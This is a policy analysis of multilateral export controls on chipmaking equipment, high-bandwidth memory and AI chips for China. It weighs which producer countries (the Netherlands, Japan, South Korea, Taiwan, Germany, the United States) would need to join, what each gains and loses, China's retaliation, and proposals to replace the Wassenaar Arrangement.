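### One group or several

| Product | Smallest group that could withhold it now | Added if the control must last | Chinese substitute, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
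| EUV machines | Netherlands | Germany, United States | In development |
| Immersion machines | Netherlands, Japan | Germany, United States | First machines in factory trials |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Netherlands, Japan | Production planned, with low yields |
| AI chip fabrication | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Netherlands, Japan | 7-nanometre-class chips made on foreign machines |

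No country belongs to all four of the groups that would suffice today. The Netherlands and Japan could control lithography without Taiwan or South Korea, and a control on memory does not need Taiwan. A government that wants to withhold all four products for many years needs all six countries. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* proposes the same six for a "CoCom 2.0", although its plan would start with equipment alone. Governments should therefore decide what to control before they invite members, because each extra product brings in another government with its own interests and, under a consensus rule, a veto.

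The groups in the table could withhold products from China, but the producers also matter to a mutual-restraint regime. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because the chain is so narrow. Counting chips from the start requires access to the fabs, and therefore the cooperation of Taiwan and South Korea. Inspectors would also need access to any Chinese fab making AI chips, so a Chinese substitute that weakens a supplier group would be another site to inspect under a mutual-restraint regime.

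A control needs an indispensable producer's firms to comply, but it may not need the producer's government to agree. The United States took this approach with South Korea in December 2024, when it judged that Seoul had no equivalent controls and applied the foreign direct product rule to high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment sold from South Korea. The rule works as long as foreign firms depend on American technology and fear American penalties. But it gives them a reason to design American parts out of their products, and it doesn't make a reluctant government investigate smuggling. The rule can fill a gap for a while, but a permanent regime needs licensing officers and customs inspectors who want it to succeed.

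### What happened when one producer joined late

The immersion machines offer the best evidence on partial membership. The first Japanese and Dutch controls took effect six to eight months after the January 2023 understanding. According to Just Security, the Netherlands did not require licenses for older immersion models until September 2024, more than 19 months after the understanding.

Chinese firms used the time to buy chipmaking equipment. Imports rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data that CSIS cites. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan. The figures cover all kinds of chipmaking equipment, and some of the growth would have happened anyway because China was building many fabs for simpler chips. But the understanding was public by then, which gave buyers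 who expected a ban a reason to order early. Just Security reports that Chinese firms stockpiled the older immersion models in particular.

Just Security concludes that the stockpile of older immersion machines let Chinese firms make more advanced chips than they otherwise could have. In a single pass, an immersion machine cannot print lines as close together as a 7-nanometre chip requires. A chipmaker can instead split the pattern across two or more masks, a technique called multi-patterning. It prints and etches one set of lines with wide gaps between them, then prints the next set in the gaps. Every extra pass takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last, so costs rise and more chips fail. SMIC accepts this because it cannot buy EUV machines.

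It is hard to say how many of those chips China owes to the delay, since SMIC already had immersion machines before 2023. The stockpiled machines should wear down over time, because the Dutch government has reportedly declined to renew ASML's licence to service its machines in China and supply spare parts. Even so, if a producer joins two years late, the machines it sold in the meantime may make chips for a decade. A regime for equipment should therefore have every indispensable producer's licensing rules ready before it announces anything.

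### Which allies have the legal powers

A willing government also needs a law that lets it act. In March 2025 CSIS compared the allies' powers to impose controls on listed goods, named end users, end uses, and services such as engineering help. "Weapons" in the table means weapons of mass destruction.

| | Own additions to the control list | End users | End uses | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
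| United States | Yes, also for single countries and foreign-made goods | Entity List, with many Chinese chip firms | Weapons, military, advanced chip production in China | Weapons, advanced chip production in China |
| Netherlands, Germany | Yes, for all destinations in principle | None | Weapons, military, cyber-surveillance | Weapons, some military uses |
| Japan | Yes, for all destinations in principle | Firms linked to weapons or certain military uses | Mainly weapons | Weapons |
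| South Korea | Possible since August 2024 | Parties under UN sanctions | Mainly weapons | Weapons |
| Taiwan | Yes, with 12 categories of equipment restricted for China | Its own entity list | Mainly weapons | None |

The allies' legal powers are strongest for listing the items to be controlled. Japan based its equipment controls on a 1949 law, and the Netherlands relied on an article of the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods that lets member states act alone for reasons of public security. South Korean law used to allow controls only on items agreed in the four existing regimes. An August 2024 amendment made it possible to control items agreed in smaller groups, though South Korea had not used it for chips by the time of the survey.

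In the EU, member states decide whether to grant export licenses. The EU can require licenses for certain goods, but member states process the applications, may approve every one, and are responsible for prosecuting violators. The Netherlands and Germany would therefore need their own seats in a chip regime, whatever role the European Commission had.

The other three kinds of control have wide gaps. In Senate testimony quoted by CSIS, Wolf pointed out that the 2023 understanding did not stop Dutch or Japanese citizens from helping advanced Chinese fabs, did not list any Chinese companies, and did not specifically cover goods for China's own equipment makers. Dutch and Japanese firms could still offer what their American competitors could not. The last gap may prove the most damaging, because those equipment makers are trying to replace ASML and Nikon.

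A country can join a regime and remain a source of backfilling if it has nothing like the foreign direct product rule and its law does not apply outside its borders. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports to South Korea of several chemicals used in chipmaking. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese firms moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea. An equipment maker could try the same in a country outside a chip regime. ASML would struggle to move its lithography plants, but makers of simpler tools might manage it.

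Governments also have tools other than export law. South Korea requires ministry approval before companies export any of 76 "national core technologies", and has repeatedly blocked transfers to China on those grounds, according to a US industry association that CSIS cites. Taiwan screens its chipmakers' investments in China. Legal gaps explain only part of the allies' hesitation. The Dutch and Japanese governments eventually acted under powers they already had, so their delay also reflected commercial interests and fear of Chinese retaliation.

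### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but belongs to none of the four export control regimes. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, opposes its membership in international bodies. Taiwan has instead adopted the regimes' lists voluntarily. Its main dual-use list copies the EU's, which combines the lists of all four regimes. Taiwan therefore enforces rules that it has no vote on, and it may not even hear the discussions behind them.

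Voluntary adoption has not prevented leaks. TSMC chips reached Huawei, and CSIS describes another case involving Bitmain, a Chinese company. Taiwanese engineers worked for Bitmain remotely, and TSMC and the packaging firm ASE handled the manufacturing, so Bitmain could develop controlled AI chips without moving the engineers to China. A control on goods has little effect on engineers who send their work over the internet. Taiwan has since used its end-user powers more forcefully, adding Huawei and SMIC to its entity list in June 2025.

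The United States has tried to close the remaining gaps through a trade deal with Taiwan. Because the two governments have no diplomatic relations, they concluded the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in February 2026 through their unofficial embassies, the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office. The agreement never calls either side a state and refers throughout to "the territory represented by" each office.

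In Article 5.2, Taiwan promises to align its export controls with the American ones, "particularly" the foreign direct product rule for semiconductors, and to make sure that its firms do not backfill. It must take further steps to keep advanced chips and equipment from reaching China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It must also start the legal reforms needed to control exports for national security reasons beyond weapons of mass destruction, and to cover "intangible technologies", which could include remote engineering work. Taiwan also agrees to consult Washington on restricting its citizens' and companies' dealings with firms on the US Entity List. These duties closely match the gaps listed in the CSIS survey.

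Taiwan makes almost all the promises in the agreement. In return, the United States "may" take Taiwan's cooperation into account when applying its own export controls. Taiwan's more certain reward is a US tariff rate of 15%, according to BowerGroupAsia's *US, Taiwan Sign Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The agreement gives Taiwan no say over changes to the American rules. If "controls in force" includes future ones, as seems likely, Taiwan has agreed to follow decisions that the United States has not yet made. Either side may respond to a breach under its own law, which in practice favours the United States because its market is larger.

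The agreement with Taiwan takes effect only after both sides confirm that they have completed their internal procedures. When they concluded it, Taiwan's cabinet still had to submit it to the legislature, so Just Security is premature in treating Article 5.2 as a binding obligation. Just Security also treats the article as a model for deals with other allies, but it has limits as a model because Taiwan accepted these terms partly for lack of a better way to join a regime. The Netherlands can join any regime as a state and can therefore insist on a vote.

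A new regime could offer Taiwan more. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", a formula that avoids the question of statehood. Customs territories also handle export licensing, so the same formula would suit a supplier group, especially one that, like CoCom, had no treaty to ratify. China, which had joined the WTO shortly before Taiwan, accepted the formula there. It would be less likely to accept the formula for a group that meant to withhold chips from China, but as a non-member it would have no veto.

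## What producer states would gain and lose

Taiwan accepted one-sided terms because it had few other ways to take part. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States have more choice, and each will weigh joining a supplier group against staying out.

### Four quantities

A producer's interest in joining has four parts. Sales forgone are the profits its firms would lose by restricting exports. Exposure to retaliation is the damage China could do in response, weighted by the chance that it would. Security gained is the reduction in danger to the country itself. Influence is a say over rules that would affect its firms even if it stayed out. A government gains from joining if

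security gained + influence > sales forgone + exposure to retaliation

Nobody can put all four quantities in the same unit, so the inequality works better as a checklist than as a sum. It does help avoid the common error of measuring from the wrong starting point, because each quantity is the difference between joining and staying outside. ASML sells no EUV machines in China today, so a new regime could not take those sales away. If Washington would apply the foreign direct product rule to an outsider's firms anyway, they lose the sales whether or not their country joins, and membership mainly adds influence. Security should be measured the same way, since a small producer whose exports hardly matter gets nearly all the protection of a control without joining it.

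### How China has retaliated

China's most direct response to a chip control came in December 2024. One day after the third round of American controls, it announced that it would in principle stop exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that a separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force.

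China's rare-earth controls of 2025 affected many more countries. Rare earths are a group of metals, some of which go into high-performance magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require licences for seven of them. In October it added five more and, for the first time, claimed authority over goods that foreign factories make with Chinese rare earths. China was now using the technique of the American foreign direct product rule against the United States.

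Beijing paused the October measures for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause, but only to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licensing never stopped, as the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out.

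China's retaliation won a concession. Shortly before China's October announcement, the United States had extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and it suspended that rule for a year as part of the truce. China's October controls applied to every country, but the two governments negotiated the pause between themselves, so an ally's exposure depends partly on talks it does not attend. Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, describes both governments formalising the latest extension.

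The Nexperia dispute involved a much simpler product. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes basic chips, many of them worth a few cents. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself power to block the company's decisions, saying it feared Europe would lose know-how and production. China responded within days by barring exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged most of its chips. Carmakers warned of stoppages, and Honda cut production in North America. China then began allowing exports for civilian use, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order.

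These episodes do not prove that China would punish a state for joining a chip regime. China imposed the April 2025 controls in response to tariffs, and the Nexperia dispute was about how a company was run. But the episodes make the threat believable, and they show that the damage can reach industries, and even countries, that did not provoke it.

### When two countries' laws conflict

In April 2026 China introduced its Regulations on Countering Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction by Foreign States, which let Beijing forbid foreign companies operating in China from complying with foreign rules it considers unjustified, according to Just Security. Chinese decrees adopted this year also threaten heavy penalties for foreign firms that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

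Suppose ASML has a contract to maintain an immersion machine in a Chinese fab, and US law comes to require a licence for the spare parts because they contain American technology. The US government refuses the licence. If ASML ships the parts, it breaks US law and endangers its American supplies and its light-source factory in California. If it withholds them, it breaks its contract to obey a foreign rule, which is what the Chinese measures punish. Its only lawful options are to persuade one government to give way or to leave one of the two markets.

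Just Security argues that a common regime would remove the conflict. If Dutch law itself forbade the shipment, the American rule would be redundant and China would have no extraterritorial claim to object to. The legal argument is good, but China does not need a legal ground to retaliate. In the Nexperia case, the Dutch government applied Dutch law to a company on Dutch soil, and China still stopped the exports. Membership would shift some of the pressure from the firm to the government, which can bear it better but has more to lose.

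### The Netherlands

China accounted for 42% of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2025, up from 27% in the previous quarter (Taipei Times, 2025). ASML expects that share to be about 20% in 2026, according to Zhang's article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). The company forecasts total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion this year (金融界, *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望*, 2026), so China should bring in about €9 billion.

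A regime that covered only immersion machines would cost less than that, because ASML also sells older types to China. Not every lost order would reduce ASML's income, because the company cannot keep up with demand. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by as much again in 2028, but no longer thinks the 2027 increase is enough. A machine withheld from a Chinese fab could go to one in Taiwan or South Korea. Just Security counts this as a benefit to those countries, because their chipmakers would no longer compete with Chinese buyers for ASML's machines.

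The Netherlands could hardly choose a cheaper time to give up Chinese orders, because the shortage lets ASML sell those machines elsewhere. ASML's customers expect the shortage to last until at least 2028, but a regime might last decades. ASML also cannot redirect its income from maintaining machines already in China, which IO+ says is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year.

Its exposure to retaliation is harder to estimate. ASML relies on Chinese rare earths for critical components, according to the market research firm TrendForce. A shortage of rare-earth magnets could delay machines for every customer, including those meant to replace Chinese buyers.

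The Netherlands stands to gain more influence than most producer states. Its government opposes the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would extend American controls to equipment makers in allied countries if their governments failed to adopt matching ones. The Dutch can raise objections in Pax Silica, the US-led group on chip supply chains that they joined in June 2026, but the group rests on a non-binding declaration, as IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) explains. A regime that decided by consensus would give them a veto over the common control list, though the veto would be worth little if the United States kept the right to impose stricter controls alone.

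### Japan

Japan sells China both chipmaking machines and the materials they consume. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest equipment maker, earned about half its revenue in China in mid-2024 and about two-fifths a year later. Most of the company's deposition, etching and coating machines have competitors, so Japan has more reason than the Netherlands to worry about losing sales to rivals. Chinese fabs also depend on Japanese photoresist and would have to stop production without it. But withholding it would be expensive for Japan, because buyers order it continually and would work hard to replace it.

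Japan also has the longest experience of Chinese pressure. In 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near islands that both countries claim, and rare-earth shipments from China to Japan dried up for about two months. Tokyo responded by financing Lynas, an Australian mining company, and building up stocks. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from around 90% to around 60%, but this took more than a decade and left China as the main supplier. In 2025 Suzuki had to halt production of one of its cars in Japan, reportedly because of the export licensing China introduced that April. In January 2026 China banned dual-use exports to Japan's military and to anyone helping to strengthen it, after the Japanese prime minister had said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival.

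The January ban confirms that Japan is exposed to pressure from Beijing, but staying out of a chip regime would not protect it, since Beijing imposed the ban over a remark about Taiwan. Japan is also close to where a war over Taiwan would be fought, so it would probably gain more security from a working control than any European member would.

### South Korea

Samsung and SK Hynix cannot move their fabs in China, whereas ASML can send a machine to another customer. Samsung makes NAND, the memory that stores data in phones and data centres, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, according to 권 (2026), in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민[종합]*. These plants need a steady supply of equipment to stay competitive, and much of that equipment is subject to US law.

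Until the end of 2025, a special status let both companies bring American equipment into the plants without individual licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) presented ending that status as fair to competitors that had to apply for licences. *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026) explains that the firms now depend on annual licences that limit quantities and exclude equipment for upgrades or extra capacity. As of 9 December 2026, neither company was known to have received its permit for 2027.

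SK Hynix's plans in New York show what producer states can lose under the arrangement. Its American subsidiary Solidigm wanted to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants there, funded partly by increasing output in Dalian. Company executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). SK Hynix argued that it would only be filling an empty clean room, the dust-free hall in which chips are made. The official in charge of export controls replied that the United States did not want more American equipment adding capacity in China. According to 권, Reuters reported on 4 December that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan, though the company says it has not made a decision. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, sees a contradiction in Washington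 wanting Korean companies to invest in the United States while it restricts the Chinese operations that could help pay for that investment. The officials also had a case, since expanding the Dalian plant would put more production capacity within China's reach.

China also has leverage over the same firms. Downing (2026) reports in *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* that a draft Chinese rule would require a licence to export the technology for bonding the wafers that make up the newest NAND. Samsung and SK hynix have reportedly licensed patents on this technology from the Chinese memory maker YMTC, so China could use the rule to retaliate without restricting exports of minerals or magnets.

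South Korea therefore already bears much of the burden of a regime without having a vote in one. American rules also reach its firms outside China. The US rule of November 2026 cut back a fast track that chipmakers used to process orders from designers in third countries, and *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports concern about the effect on Samsung's contract manufacturing and Korean packaging firms. Influence is the largest gain South Korea could make from joining a regime, but a seat would provide it only if the regime's rules covered members' plants in China. Otherwise the United States alone would still decide the licences for Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian. South Korea has one commercial gain that the Dutch and Japanese mostly lack, because controls on memory equipment also hold back CXMT and YMTC, the Chinese companies trying to take its firms' customers.

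### Germany

German companies would lose few sales if Germany joined, mainly of parts they sell directly to Chinese chipmakers and equipment builders. China already cannot buy the EUV machines that contain Zeiss optics and Trumpf lasers. Zeiss optics reach China inside ASML's DUV machines, but a Dutch control would end that trade whether or not Germany joined.

Joining would expose the rest of Germany's economy to Chinese retaliation. Germany and China trade about €250 billion worth of goods a year, and cars, machinery and chemicals matter far more to the German government than lithography parts. China could respond to a control on mirrors by putting pressure on a German carmaker. The security benefit is remote and shared with other countries, which helps explain Germany's reluctance over Zeiss in 2024. Yet staying outside the regime would give Germany only limited protection. German carmakers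 were among the firms that feared running out of Nexperia's chips because of a decision by the Dutch government.

### The United States

The United States has asked other countries to give up sales, and its own firms have also lost substantial sales. Nvidia sold about $17 billion of products in China in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or 13% of its total sales. In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier rules, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge on stock and orders it could no longer use. Equipment makers have lost their most advanced Chinese customers but kept many others. China still provided 37% of sales at Applied Materials and 42% at Lam Research, the two largest American equipment makers, in their 2024 financial years. Allied officials sometimes cite such figures when Washington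 asks them for more restrictions.

In August 2025 the US government let Nvidia resume selling the H20 in China in return for 15% of the revenue, and its share for the H200 is 25%. Dutch critics cited by IO+ point to this arrangement when they ask why ASML should accept tighter limits on grounds of national security. They are right that the US position is inconsistent, but their argument is weaker for machines, because these go on producing chips for years.

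Washington then tightened its rules on remote access in November 2026. *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group's analysis of American technology controls, concludes that the most likely course is a muddle between bargaining and strict enforcement, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. Such swings make a regime less valuable to other countries, because a government that gives up sales to keep computing power from China gains less if the United States may sell China that power the following year.

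The United States would lose influence. It now writes rules that bind foreign firms, consults allies when it wants to and trades controls away when it needs something from Beijing, as it did with the ownership rule in 2025. A regime worth joining would limit that freedom. In exchange, allied officials would investigate smuggling and stop their own engineers from servicing Chinese fabs, which Washington can't impose from outside.

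### Why each producer wants the others to restrict

Even producers that agree on the danger may fail to act on it. For example, if two countries make competing machines and only one restricts exports to China, that country loses sales worth 3, the other gains those sales, and China gets its machines anyway. If both restrict, each loses 3 in sales but gains security worth 5, for a net gain of 2. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

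| | B restricts | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A +2, B +2 | A −3, B +3 |
| A sells | A +3, B −3 | A 0, B 0 |

A does better by selling, whatever B does. If B restricts, A gets 3 by selling and 2 by restricting. If B sells, A gets 0 by selling and loses 3 by restricting. The same is true for B, so both sell and end up with 0, although both would prefer the 2 they would get if both restricted. Retaliation makes matters worse, especially for a country that restricts first, because China can concentrate on it.

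A shared commitment changes the payoffs. Suppose members agree that any member that sells loses 2, perhaps through reduced access to the others' technology. If B restricts, A now gets only 1 by selling, so it prefers to restrict. But if B sells, A still prefers to sell, because it loses 2 by selling and 3 by restricting alone. The penalty therefore sustains cooperation once both countries restrict, but does not get it started. To start it, each country's duty to restrict has to take effect only when the other's does. The 2023 understanding had no such link, which allowed the Dutch delay over older immersion machines.

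The table best fits etching and deposition machines, which competing firms in several countries make. It fits EUV badly because no other firm can supply the machines ASML withholds. The Dutch can therefore secure the whole benefit of controls alone, but they also bear the whole cost. No other equipment maker can free-ride on their controls, though the Dutch might reasonably ask the countries they protect for compensation.

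The argument fails if the governments disagree about the danger itself. Suppose B values the joint control at 1 instead of 5. Joint restriction then leaves B with −2, worse than if both had gone on selling. B would reject the agreement even if it were sure A would comply, so better inspections would not help. A could offer B a payment of 2, but that would use up A's entire gain. Pressure might still bring B in, and so might evidence, which the first Trump administration reportedly used with the Dutch in 2019. Just Security's case for a new regime assumes "a common objective", so it does not address the hardest problem, which is disagreement about the danger.

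### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Industry's main objection is that controls may harm security. It argues that foreign machines and chips keep Chinese buyers dependent, and that cutting off supply would turn every Chinese fab into a customer for Chinese equipment makers that would otherwise have struggled to find any. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, made the same argument about chips.

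The mechanism is plausible, and it has started to affect non-Chinese firms. In August 2026, the Thai business newspaper Bangkokbiznews reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had been testing Chinese equipment, which costs 20% to 30% less than Western machines, as a precaution against tighter US rules. But controls can also push buyers away from Chinese equipment. A month earlier, Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls*, described the two companies replacing some Chinese tools with non-Chinese ones for fear of the same rules. They may be preparing separate supply chains for their plants inside and outside China.

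Growth figures for China's chip industry are weak evidence that the country can replace foreign machines. Zhang cites forecasts that 146 listed Chinese chip companies will increase their combined revenue by more than 70% in 2026, and customs data showing that the value of China's chip exports rose by 103.9% in the first eight months of the year. The average price per unit rose by 95.8%, so the number of chips exported grew by only about 4% (2.039 / 1.958 ≈ 1.04). Most of the export growth came from higher prices or a more expensive mix of products.

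Defenders of controls reply that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made chips a priority of its industrial plan in 2015. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips even when it could have them. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out. If he is right, continued sales would bring in revenue for a few years but would not make China dependent for long. IO+ reports that more than 300 DUV machines that Chinese firms bought are thought to be running in the country's fabs, where they make it possible to produce Huawei's AI chips.

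Both sides can cite ASML's own statements. On the day that Dassen warned about Chinese competitors, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that their progress was not significant and that they lacked drive, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). The company has an interest in warning legislators and in reassuring investors, but both statements can be true. Chinese lithography firms may lack drive because their customers can still buy from ASML, in which case a ban would give them more reason to compete.

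Besides motivation, a newcomer needs parts, materials, skilled engineers and working machines to learn from, and controls can withhold these. Restricting finished chips creates demand for Chinese ones and does nothing by itself to stop China making them. Restricting equipment creates demand for Chinese machines too, but it also slows the fabs that would have made the replacement chips. Industry's objection is therefore stronger against chip controls on their own than against controls on machines and their components. The case is less clear for a ban on servicing, because critics quoted by IO+ expect Chinese chipmakers to take apart and copy machines that ASML no longer maintains. They can already do that, though a fab is more willing to dismantle a machine that has stopped working.

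Rhodium Group's scenarios give a rough idea of the stakes by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. If Washington takes a transactional approach and sells China remote access through American cloud companies, the American advantage in 2030 is fivefold with slow growth in Chinese chip production and threefold with fast growth. Under strict enforcement, with no H200 sales, the advantage is seventeenfold with slow growth and fivefold with fast growth.

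Strict controls therefore give the larger lead whether Chinese production grows quickly or slowly. Industry claims, however, that the controls themselves determine how quickly it grows. If that claim is entirely right, and strict controls lead to fast growth while allowing sales leads to slow growth, the lead in 2030 is fivefold either way. Strict controls would still produce a wider lead before then, twelvefold in 2027 compared with about sevenfold at most if sales were allowed. But after 2030 China would have a stronger chip industry than if sales had been allowed, and American firms would have lost years of sales. A government that expects the most dangerous period within the next few years should accept that tradeoff, but one that expects a contest lasting decades has good reason to hesitate.

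## Shared aims as the test of membership

Pressure or payment can bring a doubtful government into a supplier group, but both are expensive, and a government that never believed in the controls will probably enforce them badly. It would be simpler to invite only governments that already agree about the danger. Officials and analysts call such governments "like-minded", and the case for building a regime around them has three premises:

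1. Members must share an aim, because those that don't will block the controls or evade them.
2. The countries that share the aim hold enough of the supply to achieve it.
3. A small group decides faster than a large one.

Those who argue that the regime should be small usually begin with the Wassenaar Arrangement as a cautionary example. Its many members have no common aim regarding China, and they find it very difficult to change its control list.

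### How the Wassenaar Arrangement got stuck

Wassenaar started in 1996 with 33 members and now has 42. They include Russia, India, Turkey, the United States, Japan, South Korea and most of Europe, but not China. Members report certain transfers of dual-use goods to one another twice a year, and each December they meet in Vienna to revise the common list, where every change needs unanimity. According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, adding a technology can take up to three years, which is longer than Nvidia takes to release a new generation of AI chips.

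Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Wassenaar's slowness has turned into deadlock. Just Security reports that Russia has vetoed updates and kept emerging technologies off the list. Wolf and Weinstein, in *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed*, point to the December 2022 meeting, where allied members could not get consensus on significant proposals. The other members cannot remove Russia either, because Wassenaar has no procedure for expulsion and any attempt would need a unanimous vote, including Russia's own.

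A veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement does not stop a government from controlling a product by itself. The arrangement's control list is a minimum, and the United States has gone far beyond it. But Wolf and Weinstein found in 2023 that few other governments had the legal power to control much outside the existing regimes' lists. In countries without that power, a Russian veto could also keep a new chipmaking tool off the national list. South Korea was in this position until it changed its law in 2024.

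Removing Russia would end its vetoes but would not give the remaining members a common aim. Under Wassenaar's founding document, the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", so a control openly aimed at China would break its terms even if every member voted for it. American allies have also long disagreed with Washington about selling to China. In the 1990s China launched Project 909, a programme to build a domestic chip industry. According to CSIS, equipment makers from Japan, the Netherlands and Germany quickly sold it sensitive machines while American regulators were still discussing whether to let their own firms do so.

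Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not members of Wassenaar but have adopted similar controls, a success that a smaller group might find hard to repeat. A trading state can easily copy a technical list that names no target. But Singapore does business with both the United States and China, and copying a list that a few countries had drawn up against China would be a political act. A small regime's members might therefore agree more easily, but fewer outside states might copy their controls.

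### Carrying on without Russia

In January 2024 American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", in which the other members would either exclude Russia or continue without it. They reached no conclusion. CSIS warns that an attempt to exclude Russia could drive away other members, leaving a "minus several". Abolishing the arrangement would also cause problems, because many countries base their dual-use laws on its lists. The practical option was for members to adopt the blocked controls nationally.

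The European Commission proposed a legal framework that would let EU member states adopt controls negotiated at Wassenaar even if Russia vetoed them. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the Commission, argued for a single EU list because goods move freely inside the EU's internal market, so a product controlled by one member state can be sent to another that does not control it and exported from there. European industry groups disagreed about the remedy. The VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 engineering companies, wanted Wassenaar members to implement the discussed controls whatever Russia did, while two Swedish trade associations wanted the EU to set up its own regime.

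CSIS's timeline shows that ten governments introduced new or wider controls between February and October 2024: France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain, Australia, the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Norway. Most of the controls covered semiconductors or quantum computing, and the governments did not need a new institution to adopt them. They were probably able to move faster because the allies had already put proposals to Wassenaar in 2022. Even so, the episode suggests that many governments can act quickly once they agree on what to control.

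On 6 September 2024 BIS tried to formalise this loose coordination by creating a licence exception, which lets exporters ship a controlled item without applying for a licence. The main condition was that the destination country had equivalent controls on the same item. Japan, Australia and nine European countries qualified. The exception covered 24 technologies, but not every qualifying country was eligible for all of them.

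Suppose Italy controls a type of quantum computer just as the United States does, but has no matching rule for a certain chipmaking tool. An American firm could then ship the computer to Italy without a licence but would still need one to ship the tool. A country can therefore belong to the arrangement for one product but not for another. Existing members do not have to invite it and cannot veto it. Easier trade with the United States gives a government a reason to write the control into its own law.

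This design judges a government's aims by its actions, which are harder to fake than a declaration. As a basis for a chip regime, it has three weaknesses. First, the United States alone decides whose controls are equivalent, and CSIS expects that Washington may resume applying its own law abroad where partners don't follow. Second, two governments with equivalent control lists can both require a licence for the same etching machine, yet one can approve every application from a Chinese fab while the other refuses them all. Third, the eleven countries did not include South Korea or Taiwan, and no control on high-bandwidth memory or chip fabrication can work without them.

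### Two designs for a new regime

Wolf and Weinstein want a fifth regime to work beside the existing four. Wolf ran the American controls on dual-use goods from 2010 to 2017, and Weinstein was a researcher at Georgetown University when they made the proposal. The new regime would take over the non-proliferation work that Russia obstructs and address problems the older regimes were not set up to handle, such as China's military use of commercial technology and the use of technology to violate human rights.

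They suggest that the United States and South Korea could lead the effort with other close allies, but they name no charter members. Since a regime may take many years to create, they propose ten standards that allied governments could adopt in the meantime. An export control agency should be able to act quickly against unlisted items and against particular countries, companies and uses. It should have enough staff, coordinate its licensing with allies and share declassified intelligence. Governments should also promise not to use export controls purely for protectionist or mercantilist ends. The United States takes a cut of Nvidia's sales to China, which seems to conflict with that promise.

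Wolf and Weinstein answer three objections they often hear. Some officials say they have no time to build a regime. Wolf and Weinstein reply that the agencies should ask their legislatures for more staff, because every alternative will cost more in the end. They accept that Chinese retaliation is a legitimate worry, but argue that a coalition can soften its effects, as Lithuania's partners did when China punished Lithuania in a dispute over Taiwan. Other critics say that no country has a clear vision of which technologies the regime would cover or who would belong. Wolf and Weinstein reply that the allies should create that vision together. This is sensible advice, but it means the founders would have to develop a shared aim, while the case for a like-minded group assumes they already have one.

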